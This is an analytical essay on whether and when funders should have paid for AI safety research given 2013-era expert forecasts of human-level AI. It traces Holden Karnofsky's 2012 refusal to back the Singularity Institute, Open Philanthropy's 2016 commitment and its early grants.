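Karnofsky rejects the argument that one should assign a sizeable probability to something merely because people cannot recognise very small probabilities. He writes that being unable to prove something is unlikely is not a reason to think it likely. If it were, a donor would have to assign every imaginable technology a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

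A sceptic can therefore argue for a low figure, but needs reasons other than doubts about the surveys. In the simple model above, a chance below 1% for the 20 years from 2013 requires a first-year chance below about 1 in 1,900. Someone who held that view in 1956 would have given a full century of AI research only a 5% chance of success. That opinion is possible, but it is a strong claim about how difficult the problem is.

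The sceptic could instead dismiss the polls as noise and claim to know on other grounds that early arrival is practically impossible. A donor who otherwise accepted TOP100's 24% would have to be more than 96% confident in this view to put the probability of early arrival below 1%. Using the 14% figure, which allows for the wording of the question, the donor would still have to be more than about 93% confident. The evidence against expert forecasters is good, but it doesn't justify that much confidence, and it bears only on whether the polls are noise.

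Wide agreement among AI scientists that the machine was at least a century away could have helped, but as Muehlhauser observes, there was no such agreement, and even off-the-cuff answers are enough to show this.

Knowledge of specific obstacles would most strengthen the sceptic's case. Karnofsky saw a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. In the life sciences, he thought, one could often point to several difficult steps, some with unavoidable delays for experiments and regulators. He would have given early AI a much lower probability if his technical advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, or if the surveyed experts had named a much later year for a 10% chance of its arrival.

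Hanson's argument from slow progress in each subfield was the right kind of argument, but it supported an early-arrival probability below 1% only for a donor who was almost sure that progress would not accelerate sharply.

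## A funding decision worked through with the 2013 numbers

Doubts about the experts reduce the chance of early arrival but do not bring it near zero, so a funder still had to decide how to respond. Suppose that in early 2014 a foundation has $100 million to spend over ten years. It knows that the TOP100 authors' median estimates were 2024 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2050 for a 50% chance. It has to decide whether to fund safety research and when that research should be ready. The budget, the period, the lead time and all the costs below are illustrative, and readers can substitute other values in the same formulas.

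### When to be ready

Preparing too early is wasteful, because researchers who don't know what the machine will look like may solve the wrong problem, and the money could have done good elsewhere in the meantime. Preparing too late is presumably worse, because the machine is then running before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose each year early adds one unit of loss and each year late adds k units. If the research is ready in year r and the machine arrives in year T, the loss is T − r when the research comes first and k(r − T) when the machine comes first.

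Now suppose the foundation puts off readiness by a year. If the machine has arrived by then, which has probability F(r), the delay adds k units. If it has not, which has probability 1 − F(r), the delay saves one unit. The foundation should keep postponing as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, and stop where they are equal:

k × F(r) = 1 − F(r), so F(r) = 1/(1 + k).

The best date is the year when the cumulative probability reaches 1/(1 + k). If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, k is 1 and the best date is the median. If being a year late is nine times as bad, k is 9 and the best date is the 10% year.

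Statisticians have known this result for decades. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single forecast depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A forecaster should report the median if errors in both directions are equally harmful, and a different quantile if errors in one direction are worse. Electricity companies that depend on wind have the same problem, since a shortage of power and a surplus cost them different amounts. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains how the ratio of a user's costs determines which quantile that user needs. Gneiting also complains that people who ask for a forecast seldom specify which kind they want, so some forecasters give their mean, some their median, and others a value that suits their own losses.

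The table applies the rule to TOP100's medians, with straight lines between them and a ten-year lead time.

| Cost of a year late (a year early = 1) | Probability of HLMI by the best date | Best date to be ready | Date to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2 | 33% | 2039 | 2029 |
| 3 | 25% | 2034 | 2024 |
| 9 | 10% | 2024 | 2014 |
| 19 | 5% | 2018 | 2008 |

A foundation that considered starting too early and starting too late equally bad could have waited until 2040 to fund the subject. With k at 9 it had to start at once, and with k at 19 it was already six years late. The 10% year is therefore the right date only for someone who thinks lateness is about nine times as bad as earliness, and that ratio cannot come from a survey.

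A longer programme makes an immediate start easier to justify. If the research takes fifteen years, starting in 2014 means being ready in 2029, when TOP100's curve is at 18%. Starting immediately is then the best choice for a k of about 4.7. If the research takes twenty years, a k of about 3 is enough.

But the lead time is uncertain. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compares research that must proceed in stages to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is begun. He could not tell how many years ahead such work had to start, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. With a two-year lead time, a foundation whose k was 9 could have waited until 2022.

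Two years may be enough for an existing team to solve a defined problem, but it is too short to train new researchers or found a field. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met about ten years earlier. Dafoe was trying to found that field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. The foundation could not have known about that example in 2014, but it did know roughly how long a doctorate takes. Ten years is a reasonable guess for how long it would take to build a field that had almost no researchers.

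### Whether to pay

The rule for the date assumes that the research is worth having. To check this, the foundation can compare it with the best other use of the money. Let p be the chance of HLMI by 2033, q the chance that HLMI leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and N the number of people alive. The expected number of deaths is p × q × N. If the foundation could instead save L lives through an ordinary charity, the research must remove at least the fraction

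x = L / (p × q × N)

of the risk to do as much good. This is the break-even risk reduction.

If a good charity saves a life for $5,000, $100 million saves 20,000 lives. N is 7.2 billion, the figure in UN News' *World population projected to reach 9.6 billion by 2050* (2013). q is 8%, the average probability that the TOP100 authors gave to an existential catastrophe. The three values of p in the table are the one from the TOP100 medians, the one from the TOP100 mean years, and the minimum, which assumes that everyone who did not reply would have answered zero.

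| Chance of HLMI by 2033 | Expected deaths | Break-even risk reduction | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 138 million | 0.014% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10% | 58 million | 0.035% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1.5% | 8.6 million | 0.23% | 1 in 430 |

Even with the lowest probability, the whole programme would only have to remove about a quarter of one per cent of the risk.

The $5,000 is a round number, but a plausible one. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012), a review updated in November 2013, estimated that the charity's bed nets saved a child's life for about $3,400, and warned readers not to take such estimates literally. At that price the $100 million would save about 29,000 lives, and the middle row's break-even would rise to 0.051%. But the charity could not have used the money. GiveWell had just removed it from its list of top charities because it had received more than $10.6 million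 on GiveWell's recommendation and still had not arranged a distribution large enough to spend most of it. A foundation with ten times as much would have had to fund other programs, probably at a higher cost per life, and each doubling of that cost halves the break-even.

Bed nets also mainly save small children, who have more years left to live than the average person. If the foundation counted a child's life as worth twice an average one, the break-even would double.

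### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying p by q is more doubtful than the price of a life, because Müller and Bostrom did not ask how likely a catastrophe was if HLMI arrived by 2033. Respondents might have given a higher figure for such an early arrival. The question was about the effect "in the long run", so they might also have had in mind a catastrophe in the next century, which few of the 7.2 billion would live to see. People might also survive an existential catastrophe under the permanent control of machines.

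The averages also do not show whether the same experts gave high answers to both questions. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2033 and a 16% chance of a catastrophe, while another gives zero for both. Their averages are 10% and 8%, which multiply to 0.8%. But the first expert's answers imply a 3.2% chance of a catastrophe from early HLMI and the second's imply none, so the average risk is 1.6%. If the first expert had answered 20% and zero, and the second zero and 16%, the averages would be the same, but neither expert's answers would imply any such risk. The small Oxford poll of 2011 found a correlation between early dates and extreme results, which suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

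The calculation also assumes that the research reduces risks that arise before it is finished. Ten percentage points of TOP100's 24% fall before 2024, and excluding them raises the break-even from 0.014% to 0.025%. If half of the 10% in the middle row also falls before 2024, the break-even there doubles to 0.07%. The third row is affected most, because its 1.5% is a minimum for arrival by 2024 and there is no minimum for later years. A foundation that relied only on this minimum would have had to fund work that could be useful before it was complete.

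The table makes a larger error in the other direction by counting no benefit after 2033, although much of what people learned about controlling machines would presumably still be useful in 2050. If HLMI is certain to come eventually and the research keeps its value, the foundation can use the full 8% regardless of when HLMI arrives. Expected deaths are then 576 million and the break-even is 0.0035%, a tenth of the middle row's figure.

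On that assumption, the chance of early arrival affects when the foundation should pay more than whether it should.

### Paying in 2014 or in 2019

Suppose a ten-year programme does a fixed amount of good if it finishes before the machine arrives, and none if it finishes later. Based on TOP100's medians, it has a 90% chance of finishing in time if it starts in 2014 and an 82% chance if it starts in 2019. The five-year delay therefore reduces the programme's expected value by only about 9%. If researchers in 2019 could do even 10% better work because they knew more about AI, the foundation should have waited.

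Ord thought that nearsightedness could make the difference far larger than 10%. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, since it might concern the wrong kind of AI or a problem that ordinary AI research would have solved anyway. He also planned around the poll's 50% years, 2040 and 2050, and concluded from them that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away.

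He still wanted work to start early, beginning with the field's direction and growth. He suggested that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. A foundation that followed his advice in 2014 would have spent most of its money on people and on deciding what to study. It would also have funded some technical research, mainly to find out whether the risk was real and to make the subject respectable enough for other academics to join.

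Ord later added a postscript to the essay with a "major additional reason" for early technical work, which he had learned from Cotton-Barratt. A foundation in 2035 can still help if HLMI has not yet arrived, but not if it has, so early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it.

Cotton-Barratt put this into a formula. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. An extra unit of work then adds a benefit proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. If ten units of work come before an early machine and a hundred before a late one, one more unit is worth about ten times as much in the early case. The value of aiming at early arrival, relative to late arrival,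 is the product of three ratios:

(probability early / probability late) × (relevance of present work if early / relevance if late) × (total work if late / total work if early).

He uses "early" to mean within 20 years and "late" to mean the 50 years after that. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
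| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The product of the medians is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though these researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which present work matters only because it attracts more work later. The relevant ratio in this model is between the amounts of work people have already done on each case, and its median was 3. Multiplying this by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and concluded, weakly, that the early cases deserved more attention.

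The estimates are too few and too varied to support more than that. The result ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest value of every ratio in the table, to about 150, using the highest. But his colleagues' view of the dates was not extreme. TOP100's medians imply a probability ratio of about 0.4, which would raise the first model's result to 6 and the second's to 1.2, so both would favor early arrival.

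The extra weight also changes the comparison between 2014 and 2019. Waiting until 2019 loses the cases in which HLMI arrives between 2024 and 2029, which have a probability of about 8%. If each of these counts ten times as much as a later case, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the research almost twice as good. A foundation that expected a modest improvement should therefore have started in 2014, but one that expected a tenfold improvement on narrow technical questions, as Ord thought plausible, should still have waited to fund work on them. Both calculations leave out discounting and the return on money saved, which *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes in a model that sets one funder's spending for each year.

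The case for giving early arrival extra weight is stronger for researchers than for funders. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note written when the field was much larger, argues that people who can begin useful work immediately should concentrate on early arrival. Funders may achieve more if arrival is later, because a new organisation needs time before it can spend a large sum well. This constraint was strong in 2014, when $10 million a year was about five times the combined budgets of the two main institutes and money could not quickly produce more experts. The possibility of early arrival gave such a foundation a reason to start building the field at once, but not a good reason to spend the $100 million quickly.

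### Would the same rule have called for funding in 1973?

More than a quarter of Michie's respondents named a date within twenty years, which under the assumptions made earlier puts their average probability of human-level machines by 1992 at 14% or more. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe was also 8%, that about four billion people were alive, and that a life cost only £100 to save. The £4,000 Michie requested could then have saved 40 lives, so his study would have been worth funding if it removed about a millionth of the risk. Under the rule, a funder should clearly have paid. Since no such machine appeared by 1992, a critic can say that the rule gives false alarms.

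It does, but anyone who prepares for a 10% chance should expect the event not to happen nine times out of ten. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone may reasonably put early arrival at 1%, and that in most of the cases where it does not happen, people who understand the subject better will later think the probability was practically zero. He adds that it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. If the event does not happen, that is weak evidence against the decision to prepare, although a long series of such cases would be evidence that the probabilities were too high.

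Judging the rule by all its false alarms is fairer than judging a single decision. Suppose a funder had spent the equivalent of $100 million in each decade from 1973, and the first four programmes achieved nothing. The charity could have saved 100,000 lives with the money for all five. If the last programme had to offset all those lives, its break-even would still be small, rising from 0.035% to 0.17% with the 10% figure and from 0.014% to 0.07% with the 24% figure.

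The objection is stronger against large sums than against small ones. In 1973 hardly anyone could have said what a hundred researchers on controlling intelligent machines should work on. A two-year study for £4,000 was a reasonable way to find out, and it hardly seems a mistake even though the machines didn't come. The rule would have led to a bad decision only if a funder had assumed that a grant a thousand times larger would remove a thousand times as much of the risk.

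### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Another objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by billions of lives can justify anything. The break-even figures are open to this objection. However likely HLMI is, spending $100 million on safety research matches the charity if it has one chance in 360,000 of preventing the deaths of 7.2 billion people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill describes a similar case, in which someone spends $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Many people would call this fanatical when the money could help others with near certainty.

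A 10% chance of HLMI and an 8% chance that it ends in catastrophe, though, are ordinary risks of the kind people insure against. Only the last factor in the foundation's calculation, the difference that one foundation makes, is very small. That is normal for a contribution to a large shared effort, such as one person's vote or one researcher's work on a vaccine.

Because the calculation counts only people who are already alive, its result has a ceiling, and it doesn't justify every proposal to reduce extinction risk. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100, or about one in three billion altogether. With 7.2 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving between two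 and three lives, whereas a charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save about 14,000 with the same money. The paper also estimates that spending $250 billion on health systems might remove 1% of a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic. That is equivalent to about 3,300 lives, against 50 million from the charity. The calculation would reject both projects if reducing extinction risk were their only benefit, but they have others, such as protection against smaller asteroids and ordinary epidemics.

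The ceiling disappears once the foundation counts future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴ future people, which would justify spending $100 million for a one-in-five-billion chance of preventing extinction. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and at that number almost any project aimed at preventing extinction would qualify. The charge of fanaticism is serious here. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as one of the most pressing objections to their view, and reply in part that rejecting such reasoning altogether also has implausible consequences.

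A foundation in 2014 did not have to settle that argument. Shulman and Thornley show in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also warn that the appeal to future people would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

### The size of the effect

The most damaging objection to this analysis is that it focuses on the chance of early arrival, when the effect of the research was much more uncertain. Raising the chance of HLMI by 2033 from 1.5% to 24% changes the break-even by a factor of 16. But nobody in 2014 knew whether $100 million of research would remove 1% of the risk, a millionth of it, or none. The research might even have increased the risk, for instance by drawing ambitious people into building HLMI.

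Later writers have not measured the effect either. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much safety work achieves for its cost. They assume that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of catastrophes. If a tenth of the money achieves a tenth as much, $100 million removes 0.1% of the risk. That is about seven times the break-even for a 24% chance of HLMI and three times the break-even for a 10% chance, but less than half the break-even for the 1.5% minimum. On their assumption, then, the funding decision still depends on whether the funder trusts any estimate above the minimum. But their figure is a judgement from 2021, when a field of safety research already existed.

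*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches the same crux with a more detailed economic model. It also counts only people now alive, and it values each American life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do. If the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could in principle remove half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income a year. But if spending is five times less effective than Jones assumes, the best level is zero. In about a third of ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

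The foundation can at least use the break-even to work out how likely the research would have to be to succeed. Suppose it thinks the research will either remove 0.5% of the risk or achieve nothing. With a 10% chance of HLMI by 2033, it should fund the research if it thinks success is at least 7% likely. That threshold falls to 3% with a 24% chance of HLMI and rises to 46% with the 1.5% minimum. A sceptic about safety research could reasonably have refused to fund it at the 1.5% minimum, but to refuse at 10% or 24%, the sceptic would have to be at least 93% sure that the research was useless.

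A foundation that gave the good outcome a probability of only 5% could still have paid for a trial. At that probability, the full $100 million programme saves 14,400 lives in expectation, fewer than the charity's 20,000, so the foundation should not commit the whole sum. But if the first $5 million would show whether such research can work, the foundation could spend that much and give up the 1,000 lives the charity would have saved with it. It would spend the other $95 million only if the trial succeeded, a 5% chance, so in expectation it would give up about 2,000 lives and still save 14,400. Even if the trial recognised a promising field only half the time, the foundation would save 7,200 lives in expectation and give up about 1,500. In practice, a few million dollars might not have settled the question when the machines did not yet exist, but the foundation would have risked much less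 money than on the full programme.

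## One funder's refusal in 2012 and commitment in 2016

Holden Karnofsky twice had to decide whether to support AI safety research. In May 2012, as co-executive director of GiveWell, he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In May 2016, as head of Open Philanthropy, he made the risks of advanced AI a major priority, citing a chance of at least 10% that AI would transform the world within twenty years. His reasons for refusing in 2012 had very little to do with when advanced AI might arrive, so the change doesn't show that he had ignored early-arrival probabilities and later noticed them.

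### Facebook before the internet

In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's opinion that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, along with his plan to attend its annual conference and learn more. He later said that he had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas in those years. He noticed that hardly any relevant experts endorsed them, and took this as a sign that there were strong counterarguments, even if he did not know them.

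In May 2011 Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype and supported the institute. In their edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky objected that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn granted the point but put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who cannot wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Karnofsky also thought there was a good chance that people working with computers would develop much better ways of thinking about intelligence before any machine became generally intelligent, making the institute's work obsolete. Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but not likely enough to bring his estimate down to single digits.

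Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what anyone imagined that attempts to defuse it would set it off. The three disagreed about whether anyone in 2011 understood the problem well enough to help. They did not argue about whether general AI would come in 2025 or 2060.

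A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained his refusal in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if it succeeded, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked its argument that a particular machine was friendly, switching the machine on would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

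Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. He called it a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the plan it has calculated. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. He believed that general AI could be a tool too, and that the institute was making the world more dangerous by encouraging people to think about agents. His other main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many separate assumptions, including a sudden jump to general AI. He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

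None of these objections is directly about timing. Karnofsky did mention, among some further doubts, whether general AI was close enough to matter, but he wrote that if those had been his only doubts, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. He probably knew that some experts gave early dates, since Alexander Kruel, who was collecting experts' estimates in interviews, had read a draft. The comparison with Facebook does depend indirectly on timing, because early arrival would leave people fewer years to invent the tools that would make existing theory obsolete. Someone who took the early-arrival probabilities seriously should therefore have found the comparison somewhat less convincing.

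### "Even a chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute was worth funding even if its arguments were weak and its chance of success tiny, because so much was at stake. This argument looks strong on paper, even with his own figures. If each of his two 90% estimates is exactly right, and they can be multiplied, then complete success by the institute would still prevent about 1% of catastrophes. With a 10% chance of HLMI by 2033 and an 8% chance that it kills everyone, preventing that 1% would save 576,000 lives in expectation. A donation of $1 million could save 200 lives through a charity that needs $5,000 to save each one. The same donation to the institute would do as much good if it had one chance in 2,900 of bringing about complete success.

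Karnofsky rejected such reasoning as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. Multiplying the reward by its probability favors handing over the wallet, however implausible the promise is. He also believed that the institute's approach might increase the risk, an objection that holds even if one accepts the multiplication. If a donation is likelier to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, higher stakes make the donation worse.

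Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its theory. He saw few impressive endorsements, and suspected that two of its most famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, disagreed with its views. The institute had no products or prizes that an outsider could use to judge its competence. Karnofsky had suggested to Tallinn that the institute develop something commercially useful along the way, such as translation software, and Tallinn answered that nobody demands by-products from the search for a cure. Karnofsky was looking for reasons to trust the researchers, whereas Tallinn's answer is reasonable for someone who already trusts them.

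He still considered work against global catastrophes, especially those that might cause human extinction, to have relatively high potential, and GiveWell planned to look into it. He advised donors who cared most about existential risk to put their money into a fund reserved for later grants. He argued that an organisation is not worth funding merely because it is the only one in its field, and that withholding money might push the institute to improve. Donors could follow this advice without concluding that AI was far off. But waiting could be harmful if AI came early, and he gave no date by which donors should stop waiting for a better recipient.

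### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read the review before Karnofsky published it. He thought some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and the rest were mistaken but had not yet been answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, also wrote longer replies that year. They argued that tool AI had its own dangers. They added that studying such proposals was part of the work they wanted to do, and that they were not committed to building one particular kind of self-improving agent. If so, Karnofsky's tool was another design that needed examining, and funding that work was sensible.

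Tallinn had already pointed out the danger that someone could create an agent by connecting the tool to a simple program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step and then takes that step. He and Karnofsky agreed that even a machine that only answers questions could be enormously dangerous, although Karnofsky worried more about a person using it to take over the world.

The replies did less to answer the doubts about the organisation. Karnofsky answered that if the institute's mission was as broad as Muehlhauser described, it needed more evidence that its staff were suited to it. Muehlhauser's main evidence was Yudkowsky's essays on rational thinking, his popular Harry Potter fan fiction and the annual conference. These were a way to attract talented people but did not show that the institute could solve technical problems in AI. The two sides mostly agreed on the argument from tiny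 probabilities, since the institute's leading figures did not want support on those grounds either.

### At least 10%, and at least 1%

By January 2014 Karnofsky was taking a wider interest in the subject. In a conversation about existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw no very sharp line between those and risks of extinction. When he announced the new priority in 2016, he replaced the question about human-level AI with one about "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

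Karnofsky gave three ways an AI system might meet this standard. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing another revolutionary technology. It might perform, at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of all wages. Or it might itself be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that transformed society. A machine could therefore be transformative without being able to carry out most human professions. This definition suits a funder better than HLMI does because it is closer to what makes AI dangerous. Transformative AI would also probably come no later than HLMI.

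He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

These two statements together imply a minimum for the probability he should have used in 2016. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the estimates that further investigation might lead to, each weighted by its likelihood. Suppose that "fairly confident" means 80% and "highly confident" means 99%. There is then an 80% chance of an estimate of at least 10%, a 19% chance of one between 1% and 10%, and a 1% chance of something lower. The average is at least

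0.80 × 10% + 0.19 × 1% + 0.01 × 0% ≈ 8.2%.

Allowing for the chance that the 10% might not hold up under scrutiny therefore lowers it only a little. A cautious funder who used 1% as the safer figure would have planned for an eighth of the risk that these confidence levels imply.

Karnofsky wrote that without this belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. This is consistent with the break-even calculation for the imaginary foundation. When the chance of early arrival falls from 10% to 1%, the share of the risk that $100 million must remove rises from 0.035% to 0.35%. A funder might accept either figure, but would rank many other projects above research that barely reached 0.35%.

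### The survey as a check

For expert opinion, Karnofsky used Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, which Muehlhauser had picked out in his review. He noted that the group's median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within twenty years of 2016. Drawing a straight line between the medians for 10% and 50% gives a 28% chance of HLMI by 2036, and doing the same with the means gives 12%, so the survey would have supported a stronger claim than he made.

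He also used the 90% years, 2070 and 2168, to answer people who thought such an extreme prediction needed extraordinary proof. He argued that if the most cited authors mostly expected HLMI well within 200 years, some chance of it in the next twenty was not such a strange idea. He did not use the 50% year.

He gave the survey little weight because he thought the experts had answered without much thought, though a much later 10% year would have changed his thinking. The survey alone could not have persuaded him to fund AI safety, but it could have made him hesitate, which is a sensible way to use weak evidence. The 10% year therefore had some influence on his funding decision.

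In his review, Muehlhauser also confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. For a funder who agreed, nearly all the probability of HLMI by 2036 fell between 2026 and 2036. A ten-year programme begun in 2016 would have finished just before that dangerous period, and one begun in 2021 would have finished halfway through it. Transformative AI might come before HLMI, so there was less time to spare than this suggests.

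### What Karnofsky relied on instead

His main evidence came from long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three technical advisers who were early-career AI researchers and also his friends. They listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and machines could not yet, and discussed how researchers might solve each one. Three other early-career researchers joined them at a meeting in Open Philanthropy's offices and helped revise the list.

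They were investigating whether transformative AI would need very many specialised discoveries or only a few general ones. Under the first view, a machine that reads scientific papers might need completely different methods from one that designs experiments, and progress would probably be slow. Under the second, the same few methods would work for both. Karnofsky thought that neither neuroscience nor the history of AI had settled this, but that recent results favoured the second view more than earlier ones had.

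Most of those results came from deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In an image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. On a standard test of speech transcription, errors fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Similar methods had worked on very different problems, and Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

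The list of problems was not clearly long. None of them obviously required decades of trial and error, and several might have the same solution. When Karnofsky combined the views of the people who worked on the list, they suggested a probability of at least 10% within twenty years.

This addresses the complaint that survey respondents had not thought hard about their answers. But six young researchers, most of whom Karnofsky knew through friends or colleagues, are a worse sample than TOP100. The objection to enthusiasts at AGI conferences also applies to them, since people who had built their careers on deep learning were likely to think it would go far. Karnofsky acknowledged that the advisers were not representative, and that readers who had not heard the discussions had no strong reason to be convinced. He had also described the conclusions, in confidence, to a significant number of other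 researchers, and few gave any sign of finding them unreasonable. That is weak support, because a researcher may think an estimate too high without thinking it absurd. Still, these conversations addressed his concern in 2010 that qualified people would have strong counterarguments, since they had not produced any.

He dismissed "even a chance" in 2012 but acted on a 10% chance four years later. He explained that in the earlier case he had little information and no idea how to assign a probability, whereas by 2016 he had explored nearly every line of inquiry he could find. He also thought that 10% was large enough for him to distinguish from smaller probabilities. For example, he saw no more than a 5% chance that within twenty years there would be a drug that worked as well against many cancers as Gleevec does against a form of leukaemia. His distinction is sound for the arrival date, but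 it does not cover the effect of the grants. That effect was still very uncertain, and his 10% estimate did not reduce the uncertainty.

He thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the most optimistic forecasts of the field's early years, and he admitted that he might be repeating that mistake. He accepted the risk because Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", in which a funder expects many grants to fail and hopes that a few great successes will make up for them.

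### The first grants

Open Philanthropy had made one large grant for AI safety before Karnofsky's announcement. The table lists the main early ones.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $0.5 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell | $5.6 million |
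| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million over three years |

The Berkeley grant was mainly meant to build a field. It funded an academic centre that could train students for years, which would be useful whether AI came early or late. The value of the OpenAI grant depended more on timing. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory that wanted to build general AI, and Karnofsky joined its board. Influence over a laboratory is most valuable if the laboratory is still among the leaders when the technology arrives, which is more likely over ten years than over forty.

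The organisation that had worried about AI longest received the smallest grant in the table. A participant in the later dispute recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered between $0.5 million and $1.5 million in 2016, and had chosen the lowest figure because of what a larger one would signal. A commenter under *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, argues that more money would have paid for a poor plan, in which a small team with perhaps a single philosopher would try to build a self-improving friendly AI. Whether or not that is fair, Karnofsky had plainly kept some of his doubts from 2012, and his new belief that AI might come soon did not much improve his opinion of the institute.

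### The dispute of December 2025

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AI too late and thought it too safe, and that these beliefs had controlled the funding. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological brains and evolution, and her median arrival date was about 2050. He also cited a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that funding decisions about his institute would rest on views like these.

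Yudkowsky did not think that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 excused Open Philanthropy. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, just as others begin to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. The passenger has mentioned the danger, but has also persuaded everyone else to stay in their seats. Yudkowsky said he would change his mind only if someone showed that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding or Open Philanthropy's public message before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

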